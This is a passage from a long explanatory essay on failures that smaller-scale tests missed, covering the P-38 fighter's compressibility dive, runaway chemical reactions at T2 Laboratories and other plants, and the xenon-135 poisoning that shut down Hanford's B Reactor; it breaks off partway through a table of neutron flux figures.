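At Mach 1 the factor becomes infinite, but the rule usually fails well below that speed. It assumes that the wing disturbs the air only slightly and that the air stays slower than sound everywhere. But air speeds up as it passes over the top of a wing, so it can reach the speed of sound there while the aircraft is still flying slower than sound. The *critical Mach number* is the aircraft's Mach number when the air first reaches the speed of sound at some point on the aircraft's surface.

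Above the critical Mach number, a pocket of supersonic air forms over the wing. It ends in a *shock wave*, where the pressure jumps across a layer thinner than a sheet of paper. If the jump is large enough, the slow air next to the wing's surface cannot push through it and breaks away from the wing. The wing then loses lift, and its drag rises steeply.

The Prandtl-Glauert rule predicts that the lift coefficient will climb faster and faster, so it is wrong about even the direction of this change. John Stack, an engineer at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, concluded in 1933 that the rule was accurate enough for most practical purposes only below the speed at which the flow broke down. According to Anderson, nobody could solve the equations for speeds between about Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.2 until the 1970s, when fast computers made numerical solutions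 possible.

### What researchers had measured by 1935

Problems near the speed of sound first appeared in propellers. Aircraft of the First World War flew at less than 125 miles an hour, but their propeller tips sometimes moved faster than sound, and the propellers then lost efficiency. In 1918 Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, engineers at the US Army's McCook Field in Ohio, built a wind tunnel that could reach 465 miles an hour. They tested six *airfoils*, the cross-sectional shapes of wings and propeller blades, with thicknesses from 8% to 20% of their front-to-back width.

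Lift fell and drag rose sharply above what Caldwell and Fales named the "critical speed". In the example Anderson reproduces, an airfoil tilted at eight degrees lost much of its lift at about 350 miles an hour. Thin airfoils reached higher speeds before this happened. A data-processing error made Caldwell and Fales's coefficients about 10% too low at high speed, but the drop in lift was far too large for the error to hide.

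The NACA then paid for experiments by Lyman Briggs and Hugh Dryden. They drilled small holes in model airfoils to measure the pressure at different points, and painted others with coloured oil to show the path of the air. Above the critical speed, the air broke away from the upper surface even when the airfoil was not tilted. Pilots knew this happened when a slow aircraft raised its nose too far, but nobody knew why speed alone would cause it.

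Stack and his superior, Eastman Jacobs, found the reason in 1934, when an optical system that makes changes in air density visible showed a shock wave on an airfoil. Theodorsen, the flutter theorist, dismissed the first pictures as an "optical illusion" because the air entering the test section was slower than sound. Jacobs showed the photographs to leading aerodynamicists at a conference in Rome in 1935. Stack had already warned in the first issue of the *Journal of the Aeronautical Sciences*, in January 1934, that the fastest aircraft were approaching 60% of the speed of sound and that designers could no longer treat air as incompressible.

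### How the P-38 got stuck in a dive

Johnson began work on the P-38 in 1936. Anderson's chapter for NASA reports that Johnson's proposal to the Army discussed the probable effects of compressibility and cited two NACA reports by Stack. Johnson knew that a thinner wing would delay these effects, so he reduced the airfoil thickness from the 18% used on an earlier Lockheed aircraft to 16% in the middle of the P-38's wing and 12% in the outer parts. His colleague Phil Coleman calculated how fast the aircraft would dive with and without the extra drag from compressibility, and Lockheed began test dives in the summer of 1941 to check his results. The drag rose, which the design had allowed for, but in some dives the nose also dropped and stayed down.

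The explanation involves the tail. A wing produces lift by pushing air down, and this downward flow, called the *downwash*, continues behind the wing. The P-38's horizontal tail stretched between two long booms that ran back from the wing, one behind each engine. This put the tail in the downwash from the middle of the wing, which was also the wing's thickest part.

When the P-38 dived past its critical Mach number, a shock wave formed on top of the wing, and the wing lost lift. This weakened the downwash, so air met the tail at a less steep downward angle and gave it more upward lift. The rising tail pushed the nose down and steepened the dive. The aircraft could then gain more speed, which kept it above the critical Mach number. Engineers called this the "tuck-under" problem.

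A second effect made recovery harder, as Hood and Allen (1943), in *The Problem of Longitudinal Stability and Control at High Speeds*, explained to aircraft designers. A stable aircraft resists changes in the angle at which it meets the air, which is usually helpful. The tail's contribution to this stability is proportional to

(*t* / *w*) × (1 − *d*)

where *t* and *w* are the amounts by which the lift coefficients of the tail and the wing rise with each degree of tilt, and *d* is the change in the downwash angle for each degree. Suppose that *t* and *w* are equal and *d* is 0.5, so that the expression equals 0.5. If shock waves reduce *w* by 30% and *d* to 0.3, the expression becomes (1 / 0.7) × 0.7, or 1. In this invented example the tail holds the nose in place twice as strongly as before, just when the pilot needs to raise it.

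One pilot said that the control stick felt as if it "was cast in about two feet of concrete", according to NASA's *Lockheed P-38 Lightning*. Hood and Allen report that the elevator, the hinged rear part of the tail that the stick moves, still worked. In wind tunnel tests of a P-38 model, moving the elevator by a given angle had about the same effect on the pitching-moment coefficient, the standard measure of how strongly the air turns the nose, at every speed up to Mach 0.725. But the elevator was too weak for the much larger task.

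Some pilots regained control as they fell. The air lower down is denser, which slows the aircraft, and warmer, which raises the speed of sound. Both lower the Mach number. Hood and Allen give a calculated example of a fairly light aircraft that loses control at Mach 0.78. Below 8,500 feet it cannot dive fast enough to reach that Mach number. Even a vertical dive entered at 400 miles an hour must begin above 20,000 feet to reach it. The Army wanted the P-38 as a high-altitude interceptor, so it would often fly high enough for such dives.

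### The death of Ralph Virden

Plane & Pilot's *Why Were P-38s Falling From The Sky?* reports that Army test pilot Signa Gilkey lost control of a P-38 in a dive in May 1941 and recovered in denser air. Lockheed responded by fitting servo tabs, small surfaces on the elevator that help the pilot move it. On 4 November 1941, Lockheed test pilot Ralph Virden took up the first YP-38, a pre-production version with these tabs, for high-speed dive tests. It crashed into a house in Glendale, California, killing him.

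Accounts of the crash differ. Anderson writes that Virden could not pull the aircraft out of a dive, and This Day in Aviation's *4 November 1941* likewise describes shock waves, an ineffective tail and a steepening dive. But Plane & Pilot reports that he died in the violent pull-out after a dive. Witnesses told the Los Angeles Times that the aircraft was near its maximum speed when its tail "simply floated away". According to Anderson's chapter for NASA, Virden then glided down to about 1,500 feet before the aircraft went into a flat spin and fell.

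The witnesses' story fits a pull-out that broke the tail better than it fits a dive into the ground. The accounts may also describe two stages of the same accident. Hood and Allen mention several aircraft that would not recover at high altitude and then, as their Mach number fell, recovered so suddenly that the pilots blacked out. Some of these aircraft broke up. A pilot who has pulled the stick fully back with little effect is still pulling when the elevator becomes effective again. If this happened to Virden, the servo tabs may have made the pull-out more violent by helping him move the elevator further, although this is conjecture.

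### The tunnel tests and the dive-recovery flap

Lockheed consulted outside experts, including Theodore von Kármán, who had helped investigate the Tacoma Narrows collapse, but they could not solve the problem. Lockheed's own wind tunnel was too slow to study it. The NACA's 8-foot tunnel at Langley in Virginia could reach 575 miles an hour, or Mach 0.75, but the NACA was reluctant to test a P-38 model there because it might come loose and wreck the tunnel. The model did thrash about in a few preliminary tests. Johnson appealed to General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, who promised that the Army would repair any damage.

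Thorough testing of a one-sixth-scale model began in December 1941, a few weeks after Virden's death. Stack and his colleagues soon saw shock waves on top of the wing. According to Anderson's chapter for NASA, Stack was the only person to correctly connect the loss of lift on the wing with the change at the tail.

The NACA continued the work in a larger tunnel at its Ames laboratory in California. Erickson (1942) found that a longer, symmetrical fuselage would make recovery easier up to Mach 0.75, but this would have meant redesigning an aircraft already in production. Erickson (1943), in *Wind-Tunnel Investigation of Devices for Improving the Diving Characteristics of Airplanes*, tested simpler changes. Thickening part of the wing helped only when the lift coefficient was below about 0.1, which is too low for a strong pull-out. Tilting the whole front part of the tail worked well, and so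 did a narrow flap under the wing, about a third of the way back from the front edge.

On the full-size aircraft, the flap would measure 9 inches from front to back. Erickson calculated that with the flap set at 45 degrees, a P-38 in a vertical dive at Mach 0.725 and 25,000 feet would pull out at 3.5 times the acceleration of gravity. The flap worked by restoring some of the wing's lift, and with it the downwash at the tail, rather than by slowing the aircraft.

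These experiments also help settle a disagreement about the cause of the dive. The wing's centre of lift may have played some part, but the tail mattered more. NASA's short account of the P-38 attributes the dive to the wing alone, with its centre of lift moving backwards and tipping the nose down. But Erickson found that flaps between the booms turned the nose up more than flaps further out did, although both had nearly the same effect on lift. He thought this was probably because the inner flaps had more effect on the downwash at the tail. Hood and Allen also report that with the tail removed, compressibility slightly reduced the model's stability rather than increasing it.

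Johnson and the NACA argued for decades about who deserved credit for the flap. Johnson wrote in 1985 that the NACA had contributed only the use of its tunnel, and he called the flaps "brakes". Anderson takes that word as evidence that Johnson never understood how they worked. Anderson's histories clearly favour the NACA, but Erickson's measurements support him on this point. At high lift coefficients, the model had slightly less drag with one size of flap than without it. Lockheed did its own flight tests. According to a letter from an NACA official, the flaps tore off and the tail broke up in one of them, but the pilot escaped by parachute. Lockheed put the flaps on production aircraft in 1944, about three years after Gilkey's dive.

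### When the wind tunnel stops working

Erickson's tests stopped at Mach 0.74, and other tunnels of the time could not go much faster. The large fans needed for more power were expensive, and power was not the only problem.

A model in a wind tunnel narrows the passage for the air, and air moving slower than sound speeds up when its passage narrows. With enough fan power, the air passing the model reaches the speed of sound. The tunnel is then *choked*, meaning that no more air can get through the gap each second, so extra power cannot make the air ahead of the model move any faster. Shock waves can spread from the model to the tunnel walls, and the measured forces then depend on those walls, which an aircraft in flight doesn't have.

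The standard equations for smooth flow through a duct give the largest model that a tunnel can hold without choking. The last column is for a round tunnel 8 feet across.

| Mach number ahead of the model | Share of the passage the model can block | Frontal area of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.9% | 3.0 square feet |
| 0.80 | 3.7% | 1.9 square feet |
| 0.90 | 0.9% | 0.4 square feet |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 0.1 square feet |

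These are ideal figures, and the struts that hold the model take up some of the permitted area. At Mach 0.95, the model and its supports could have a combined frontal area of only about 4 inches by 4 inches. A model that small has a low Reynolds number, so its results can be misleading for a different reason. At Mach 1, the permitted area falls to zero.

Anderson reports that by December 1941, when the United States entered the war, Stack had found that the flow around a wind-tunnel model essentially broke down near Mach 1, making any measurements worthless. Artillery data from above Mach 1 was little help. Researchers had long measured the drag on shells, and the English engineer Benjamin Robins noticed a sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound as early as 1742. But shells don't have wings to produce lift, and Stack complained in 1938 that most of the measurements covered speeds from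 Mach 1 upwards, whereas aircraft were approaching it from below. When the X-1 research aircraft first flew faster than sound in 1947, there was still no tunnel data on these problems above Mach 0.85.

The P-38's trouble began at lower speeds than this. Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files* reports that the model's behaviour changed suddenly at Mach 0.65, which the Langley tunnel could comfortably reach. So while choking explains why engineers knew so little about flight closer to Mach 1, it doesn't explain why they didn't find this problem before Gilkey did.

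### Why the early research did not prevent it

The P-38's loss of lift and extra drag are poor examples of unanticipated effects. Caldwell and Fales had measured both more than twenty years earlier, Stack had found the cause, and Johnson had read Stack's work. But nobody seems to have expected how the wing would affect the tail.

The published experiments tested airfoils on their own, so they could not have shown the main cause of the P-38's dive, which appeared only when engineers put the parts together. More accurate measurements of an airfoil's lift would not have helped, because the airfoil had no tail behind it. Briggs and Dryden did find in 1924 that the centre of pressure moved backwards at high speed, which might have suggested that the nose would drop. But Hood and Allen note that compressibility could make an airfoil either more or less stable, depending on its shape and lift.

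Designers could perhaps have worked it out on paper. They knew that a wing's lift produces downwash and that downwash affects the tail, so a loss of lift on the wing had to change the forces on the tail. Stack drew this conclusion once he had seen the shock waves on a complete model. But von Kármán, who had studied high-speed flow for years, did not solve the problem when Lockheed asked him, so the answer can't have been as obvious as it looks now.

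Johnson's precautions also dealt with the danger he knew about. A thinner wing raises the critical Mach number, and Coleman's calculations allowed for more drag. Both precautions were reasonable, but they may have made the aircraft seem safer in a dive than it was. The problem appeared only in fast dives, not in level flight, where the P-38 reached a little over 400 miles an hour.

A test of a complete model at Mach 0.7 would probably have found the problem before a pilot did. The Langley tunnel could run such a test. But Lockheed did not own a fast enough tunnel, the NACA was worried about damage to its own, and thorough testing started only after Virden had died. Those tests quickly showed what was wrong, but by then hundreds of P-38s were in service or on the production line.

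Other aircraft had the same weakness. Hood and Allen compared the P-38 with the B-29 bomber, the P-51 fighter and a naval fighter, and found that stability rose in all four as the wing passed its critical Mach number. They thought engineers still knew too little to write general design rules. Until that changed, they wrote, the only safe procedure was to test a model of every prototype in a high-speed tunnel before anyone dived the real aircraft beyond its wing's critical Mach number.

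## Chemical reactors: heat that a larger vessel could not shed

Tests of a wing alone could not reveal the P-38's dive, because the dive depended on how the wing affected the tail. A chemist's flask, by contrast, holds the whole reaction, with the same ingredients at the same concentrations as the factory will use. But a flask loses heat much more easily than a factory vessel does, and this can hide a danger just as well.

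One of the owners of T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive about 110 times in a one-litre reactor and reported no violent heating. On 19 December 2007, the company's 2,450-gallon reactor exploded during the first step of the same process, killing four people and injuring 32.

### How a reaction outruns its cooling

Most reactions go faster as they get hotter. If a reaction also releases heat, it warms itself, speeds up and releases heat even faster. A *thermal runaway* occurs when a reaction releases heat faster than its surroundings can carry it away.

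The whole volume of the mixture produces heat, but the heat leaves through the wall, so the square-cube law works against larger vessels. In the late 1920s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out when this becomes dangerous. In a simple form, his heat balance compares

heat produced each second = *V* × *B* × *e*^(−*E*/*RT*)

with

heat removed each second = *U* × *S* × (*T* − *C*)

In the first line, *V* is the volume of the mixture, *T* is its absolute temperature and *R* is the gas constant. *B* depends on the ingredients and the heat they release, and *E*, the activation energy, determines how sharply the reaction speeds up as it warms. In the second line, *S* is the area of cooled wall, *C* is the coolant temperature, and *U* is the heat that passes through each square metre of wall for each degree of difference between the mixture and the coolant.

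Heat production plotted against temperature is a curve that steepens, while heat removal is a straight line. In a well-cooled vessel they cross twice. The lower crossing is a steady temperature, because a mixture that gets slightly hotter loses more heat than it makes and cools back down. Above the upper crossing, the mixture makes more heat than it loses, so it keeps getting hotter and the reaction runs away.

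A larger vessel has more volume for each square metre of wall, so the heat-production curve rises relative to the heat-removal line and their two crossings move closer together. At some size the crossings merge, and the curve just touches the line. In any larger vessel, production exceeds removal at every temperature, so the mixture has no steady temperature and heats up until the ingredients run out or something breaks.

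At the tangent point, the curve and the line have the same height and the same slope. The slope of the curve is the heat production multiplied by *E*/*RT*², and the slope of the line is *U* × *S*. Setting both pairs equal gives

*T* − *C* = *RT*² / *E*

If the activation energy is 100 kilojoules per mole, a plausible value for many reactions, and the mixture is at 177°C, the difference is about 17°C. With constant cooling, such a mixture can't stay steady if it is much more than 17°C hotter than its coolant.

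The table shows a hypothetical reaction whose heat production doubles with every 10°C rise in temperature. All the vessels have the same shape, type of wall and coolant. In the one-litre flask, the mixture settles at half a degree above the coolant temperature.

| Width compared with the flask | Volume | Steady temperature above the coolant | Point of no return above the coolant |
|---|---|---|---|
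| 1 | 1 litre | 0.5°C | 72°C |
| 5 | 125 litres | 3°C | 40°C |
| 10 | 1,000 litres | 10°C | 20°C |
| 10.6 | 1,200 litres | 14°C | 14°C |
| 21 | 9,300 litres | none | none |

Moving from one litre to 125 would raise the steady temperature by less than three degrees but lower the temperature at which the reaction runs away by 32 degrees. A chemist who watched only the steady temperature might conclude that size hardly matters. Even the 1,000-litre vessel would run steadily until some disturbance heated it by another ten degrees.

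Semenov's balance assumes that the mixture is evenly stirred and that its ingredients don't run out. A real batch uses up its ingredients, so it can pass slightly beyond the tangent point without a runaway. Engineers can also vary the cooling as the temperature changes. A University of Michigan teaching problem (2021) about a chemical reactor explosion notes that a controller can hold the temperature as long as heat production stays below the maximum cooling rate. A plant can therefore run an otherwise unstable reaction, but only while the controller and the cooling both work.

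If they fail, the *adiabatic temperature rise* gives the size of the danger. This is how much hotter the mixture would get if the reaction finished and no heat escaped:

adiabatic temperature rise = heat released per kilogram / heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree

If no heat escaped, a mixture that releases 400 kilojoules per kilogram and needs 2 kilojoules to warm each kilogram by one degree would warm by 200°C, whether it was in a flask or a factory reactor. In a flask, though, most of the heat escapes before anyone can measure it. Engineers add the potential 200°C rise to the working temperature and check whether the total is high enough to start another reaction.

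### From one litre to 2,450 gallons

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate the industry, spent almost two years investigating the T2 explosion. Its report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), is labeled "Board Voting Copy", but the transcript of the CSB's public meeting, *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009), shows that the four board members approved it without amendment.

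T2's two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had run a solvent-blending business. Neither had worked with reactive processes before. The chemist took the process from old patents and ran his test batches in 2000 and 2001. T2 then went to the full-size reactor without using a pilot plant first.

The new reactor held about 9,300 litres. A vessel of that size with the same shape as the flask would be 21 times as wide (the cube root of 9,300) and have a twenty-first of the wall area per litre. By a rough calculation from the reactor's proportions, the wall area falls from about 560 square centimetres per litre to 27. If a hot flask lost half of its excess heat in half an hour (an invented figure), the large vessel would need ten and a half hours to do so through the same kind of wall. The reactor burst about two and a half hours after the operator began to heat the batch, so at that rate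 a vessel cooled only through its bare wall would still have held most of its excess heat.

In the laboratory, the chemist sometimes had to heat the mixture but never had to cool it. The first full-size batch, in January 2004, became unexpectedly hot during the first step, so T2 added cooling to that step, using a water jacket that the reactor already had for later steps.

Three of the first ten batches heated unexpectedly. The CSB calls batch 5 a runaway, but Robert Hall, who led the investigation, told the public meeting that none of the three had fully run away. Operators regained control by cooling the reactor. T2 changed the recipe in every one of these batches, so it could not isolate the cause. After batch 11, the engineer wrote to investors that full-scale production had started successfully.

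From batch 42, in July 2005, T2 made each batch one-third larger in the same reactor, and the CSB found no record of any new analysis. The extra mixture produced more heat, but the reactor was no wider. In the invented example above, a vessel about 8°C above its coolant could no longer hold a steady temperature if it contained a third more mixture with the same area of cooled wall. The example does not prove that the larger batches had this effect at T2. The company made 133 of them before the explosion, so its cooling system could evidently handle them when it worked.

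By December 2007, demand had grown and T2 was making three batches a week. At 1:23 p.m. on December 19, the operator of batch 175 had a colleague telephone the owners to report a cooling problem. The engineer came back, looked at the reactor, warned a worker that he expected a fire, and returned to the control room, 50 feet from the reactor. Ten minutes after the call, the reactor exploded with the energy of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing the engineer, the operator and two other workers. The explosion also injured 32 people, 28 of them members of the public at nearby businesses.

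### The second reaction above 390°F

Investigators wanted to know how hot T2's mixture would get if it could not lose heat. They tested samples of about 50 grams in small cells that let very little heat escape, so that the samples would behave like tons of mixture in a large vessel. To achieve similarity, they matched the balance between heat produced and heat lost, which was what mattered, and ignored the difference in size.

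In the sealed cells, the intended reaction began at about 350°F. Above 390°F, a second, more energetic reaction started between sodium metal and the solvent. At its fastest, it heated the mixture by about 39°F per second and raised the pressure by more than 500 pounds per square inch per second. Both sealed cells that held T2's normal mixture burst. In the hotter of these two tests, the temperature peaked at 1,222°F, about 870°F above where the intended reaction began. The full adiabatic rise may have been larger, because the cell burst.

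The chemist told investigators that his laboratory tests had never exceeded 380°F, which was too cool by at least ten degrees to trigger the reaction that destroyed the plant. Repeating the test 110 times did not reveal this reaction because every batch ran under roughly the same conditions.

T2's working temperature was close to the threshold too.

| Temperature | What happened there |
|---|---|
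| 350°F (177°C) | The intended reaction ran |
| 360°F (182°C) | Operators started the cooling |
| About 374°F (190°C) | Routine batches sometimes got this hot |
| 380°F (193°C) | Upper limit of the laboratory tests |
| 390°F (199°C) | The second reaction began |
| About 500°F (260°C) | Temperature and pressure began to rise very quickly |

The CSB's report gives T2 a safety margin of 40°F, measured from 350°F, whereas its investigators told the meeting 30°F, measured from the point where cooling began. Both figures may be too high. The third row of the table, taken from the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, training material from an industry group, implies a margin of only about 16°F. As a general rule for batch reactors, the group recommends staying at least 100°C (180°F) below the temperature at which a known heat-producing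 reaction starts. T2 would have fallen far short of that on any of these figures.

T2 did not know about the second reaction, but other people did. Willey, Cutlip and Fogler (2021), who turned the accident into a problem for engineering students, nevertheless call it "previously unknown". The only other American producer of the additive told investigators that it was fully aware of how the material behaved, and a 1960 patent suggests that sodium reacts with the solvent slightly above T2's normal temperature. But the patent describes how to make a chemical and does not discuss the danger, and the CSB found no published work on the hazards of this process.

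Later modelling is consistent with the CSB's account of two successive reactions. *Kinetic Modeling of the Reactions Involved in the T2 Explosion* reports that equations for the two reactions worked well, although the modellers needed special techniques to solve them because the second reaction was so much faster than the first.

### Why the relief disk opened too late

T2's reactor had a rupture disk, a thin barrier that bursts at a set pressure to vent the reactor before it can burst. The disk covered a four-inch pipe and was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Employees said the engineer had sized it for the gas the reaction produced in normal operation. The CSB found no evidence that he had considered a runaway reaction.

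The reactor normally ran at 50 psig. If cooling failed, the pressure would pass 75 psig while only the first reaction was under way. A disk set to open at 75 psig would have released the pressure then, and the sudden drop would have made the liquid boil. Boiling would have absorbed heat, and the escaping vapour would have carried some of the ingredients out of the reactor. The CSB concluded that this would probably have ended the runaway before the second reaction began, even with a vent of the same width.

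A disk set at 400 psig kept the vessel closed, so the liquid stayed in place and went on heating. By the time the disk burst, the second reaction was producing gas faster than any vent could release it. Hall told the board that no device would have been big enough.

By then, the reactor's strength hardly mattered. It was rated for 600 psig and burst at about 5,000, roughly eight times its rating. But at the rate measured in the test cells, pressure climbs from 600 to 5,000 psig in a little over eight seconds. This agrees with the investigators' estimate that the reactor burst less than ten seconds after the disk opened.

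The laboratory tests partly support the argument for venting. In two tests of the normal mixture, the investigators left the cell open to a larger container so that vapour could escape. The pressure stayed below 100 psig and the cells survived, whereas the sealed cells reached more than 1,500 psig and burst. But the open cells still reached 670 to 700°F, so boiling made the second reaction much less violent in these small samples without preventing it. The CSB's claim that a 75 psig disk would have prevented that reaction in the reactor rests on calculation, and is therefore only probable.

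### Separating the causes

The CSB concluded that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the danger of a runaway reaction. It listed two contributing causes, a cooling system with no backup and a relief system that could not handle a runaway. It did not list scale as a cause, although its report discusses scale at length, and it is easy to blame scale too much or too little.

A loss of cooling triggered the explosion. Water entered the jacket through one supply valve and left through one drain valve, so the failure of either could stop the cooling. Investigators never established which part failed. At the public meeting, a local man pointed out that Jacksonville's water is hard and would have left limescale in the jacket after 174 batches. Hall replied that any scale might have come off in the explosion. T2 had a second water source on site, but workers would have had to connect it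 by hand during those ten minutes.

Scaling up made the trigger dangerous because it removed a passive protection. The flask shed its heat through its own wall, so no valve failure could cause an accident, but the large reactor depended on machinery for cooling. T2 could have predicted this from the dimensions of the two vessels before it bought the second one.

The second reaction does not depend on the size of the vessel, so scale does not explain why T2 missed it. Investigators detected it in a 50-gram sample by heating the sample far enough and keeping the heat in. Heating the one-litre glass reactor further to look for the reaction would have been dangerous, but about six American laboratories sold suitable tests. The CSB paid about $125,000 for its own.

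T2 drew the wrong lesson from the heating in its early batches. Each time, operators cooled the reactor before the second reaction took hold, so they saw a fault they could correct. Hall said that T2 had "normalized that deviation". The incidents were good evidence that heat could build up faster than expected, but gave no evidence of what would happen above 390°F. Even on the last afternoon, the engineer expected only a fire.

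One of T2's consultants had recommended a formal hazard study during the scale-up, but the CSB found no sign that the company did one. Hall told the board that the owners had, however, spent money to protect against the hazards they knew about. Kelly Johnson's design for the P-38 had similarly allowed for the extra drag he knew about, but not for the change at the tail.

### Morton, Synthron and the wider record

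The explosion at Morton International in Paterson, New Jersey, on 8 April 1998 followed a similar course. Workers were making a dye for fuel in a 2,000-gallon vessel when the reaction began producing heat faster than the cooling could remove it. The heat then started a second reaction, in which the dye decomposed, and the vessel's contents burst through the roof. Nine employees were injured.

Gyenes and Carson report in *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* that Morton ran the process at 150°C and that the decomposition began at 195°C. The temperature chart went no higher than 150°C, so it could not show a rise towards the decomposition temperature. Morton had also increased its batch size and begun adding all the ingredients at once instead of gradually, so more unreacted material would be present if something went wrong. It made both changes without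 the safety review its own procedures called for.

Morton had less excuse than T2. In 1989 its own research unit had recommended testing the decomposition, measuring the pressure a runaway would produce, and installing equipment to shut the reaction down. The production plant adopted none of these recommendations. Two later hazard assessments did not cover the possibility of a runaway, according to the CSB's summary of the case.

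An explosion at Synthron, a company in Morganton, North Carolina, on 31 January 2006 happened without a hidden second reaction. A customer had ordered slightly more of a paint additive than the usual recipe made, so managers increased the batch by about 12%. They put nearly all of the extra reactive ingredient into the reactor at the start. Gyenes and Carson report that this raised the initial amount of that ingredient by 45% and its concentration by 27%, and that the maximum heat output rose to at least 2.3 times normal.

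The reaction overwhelmed the condenser, which removed heat by condensing solvent vapour. Dirt had partly blocked the condenser's water side, and there was no evidence that anyone had inspected or cleaned it in 30 years. Vapour escaped through a loosely clamped hatch and exploded inside the building, killing one worker and injuring 14. According to a second problem in the University of Michigan series, staff had reviewed the new recipe and checked the amounts of solvent and the boiling points, but did not realise how much faster the mixture would release heat. The 12% increase was small for a scale-up, but heat output, which mattered most here, more than doubled.

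At MFG Chemical in Dalton, Georgia, trials at an intermediate size did not help either. The company ran three batches in a 30-gallon reactor before moving to a 4,000-gallon one in 2004. By a rough calculation, this cut the wall area per gallon to a fifth. But the company used a different recipe for the full-size batch and did not appreciate how much less heat per gallon the larger reactor could shed. The reaction in the first full-size batch went out of control, and the toxic vapour sent 154 people to hospital.

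A 2002 CSB study counted 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. They killed 108 people. About 35% of the accidents were runaway reactions, or fewer than three a year. These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate for scale-up, because they include many accidents that had nothing to do with a larger vessel or a new process, and they don't include the number of reactions that companies scaled up without trouble.

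Chemical companies still make the mistake of sizing equipment only for the reaction they intend. In November 2024 a vent valve stuck closed on a reactor making caramel colouring in Louisville, Kentucky, and the sugar inside decomposed faster and faster. The reactor burst and killed two employees. The CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) found that the relief system would have needed to be four times larger. The plant made this product routinely, so the accident was not a failed scale-up. The plant's managers did not know that the sugar could react so violently. Tests in 2012 had revealed a similar hazard in another of the plant's products, but the plant had since lost that knowledge.

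## Hanford and Castle Bravo: nuclear processes that earlier work had left out

The hidden reaction at T2 Laboratories released extra heat and destroyed the plant. In 1944, at Hanford in Washington State, an unexpected process instead caused the B Reactor, the first large reactor for producing plutonium, to lose power and shut down. Nobody was hurt.

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing heat and two or three neutrons. This splitting is called *fission*. Some of the released neutrons split more uranium-235, sustaining a chain reaction, while others turn uranium-238, the more common kind of uranium, into plutonium, which the United States wanted for atomic bombs.

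Physicists at the University of Chicago worked out the basic design of the B Reactor, and the chemical company DuPont engineered, built and ran it. They had two smaller reactors to learn from. According to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*, the first, in Chicago, ran at half a watt, with brief intervals at 200 watts. The X-10 Graphite Reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which started in November 1943, had a design power of 1 megawatt, and the B Reactor had a design power of 250 megawatts. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Norman Hilberry’s Interview (1965)*, Hilberry, who had been associate director of the Chicago laboratory, compares this step to jumping "from the toy motor to the central station power plant."

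### A reactor that died and recovered

A chain reaction continues only if each fission leads, on average, to at least one more. Anything that absorbs neutrons without splitting makes this harder, including the cooling water and the aluminium tubes around the fuel. Engineers call a reactor's ability to sustain the reaction its *reactivity*, and they offset any surplus with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Dale Babcock, who led a group of DuPont's physicists and engineers, says in the museum's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)* that the B Reactor never had more than 2% surplus reactivity.

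Operators started the reactor around midnight on 26 September, according to the museum's *The Control Room*. It ran well at first and then slowly lost power. They pulled the control rods further and further out to compensate, until there was nothing left to pull, and by the evening of the 27th the reactor was dead. (The Department of Energy dates the fall in power to the 28th.)

Some people at the site thought a tube had leaked water into the graphite around the fuel, and others thought boron from the river water had formed a scale inside the tubes. Hilberry remembers worrying about sabotage. Engineers scraped the tubes and tested the scrapings for boron, but found none. Then the reactor began to recover by itself.

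John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who was advising DuPont, worked out the cause from the timing, as he explains in the museum's *John Wheeler’s Interview (1965)*. The recovery meant whatever had absorbed the neutrons was disappearing, so it was probably radioactive. The delay before the shutdown meant the reactor had first produced something harmless, which took hours to decay into the absorber. Wheeler searched a chart of radioactive nuclei for a parent and daughter that each lasted several hours, and found that iodine-135 and xenon-135 fitted. Enrico Fermi, who had led the construction of the Chicago reactor, then calculated how the control rods should have moved if xenon were responsible, and his curve matched the records.

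Xenon-135 was on the chart because physicists had already discovered it. Emilio Segrè and Chien-Shiung Wu published its half-life in 1940, according to the FRIB Nuclear Data Group's history of its discovery. But nobody knew how strongly it absorbed neutrons.

### Why xenon mattered only at high flux

A nucleus's *cross-section* measures how readily it absorbs neutrons, expressed as the area of the target it presents to them. The unit is the barn, or 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. According to Babcock, the largest cross-section known before Hanford was about 50,000 barns. He gives about 3.5 million barns for xenon-135, while the usual modern value for slow neutrons is about 2.6 million.

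Every 1,000 fissions eventually produce about 64 atoms of xenon-135, nearly all of them through the decay of iodine-135. A xenon atom then disappears in one of two ways. It can decay, with a half-life of 9.1 hours, or it can absorb a neutron and become xenon-136, which absorbs hardly any more. At steady power, production and loss balance when

*X* = (*y* × *F*) / (*λ* + *σφ*)

Here *X* is the number of xenon-135 atoms per cubic centimetre of fuel, *F* is the number of fissions per cubic centimetre per second, and *y*, the number of xenon atoms produced per fission, is 0.064. *λ* is the fraction of the xenon that decays each second, and *σ* is the xenon's cross-section. The control parameter is the *neutron flux*, *φ*, roughly the number of neutrons that pass through each square centimetre per second.

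The two kinds of loss are equal when *λ* = *σφ*, which gives

*φ* = *λ* / *σ* = (2.1 × 10⁻⁵) / (2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 8 × 10¹² neutrons per square centimetre per second

Far below this flux, almost every xenon atom decays before it meets a neutron, so it does no harm. Far above it, almost every xenon atom absorbs a neutron that could have caused a fission or made plutonium. The equation implies that the number of neutrons lost to xenon for every 1,000 fissions is

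64 × *φ* / (*φ* + 8 × 10¹²)

The fluxes in the table are rough averages calculated from each reactor's power and uranium mass (about 35 tons at Oak Ridge and 200 tons at Hanford). The last column assumes that 1,000 fissions release about 2,400 neutrons.

| Reactor and power | Average flux | Neutrons lost to xenon per 1,000 fissions | Share of all neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-10 at 500 kilowatts | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.4 | 0.02% |
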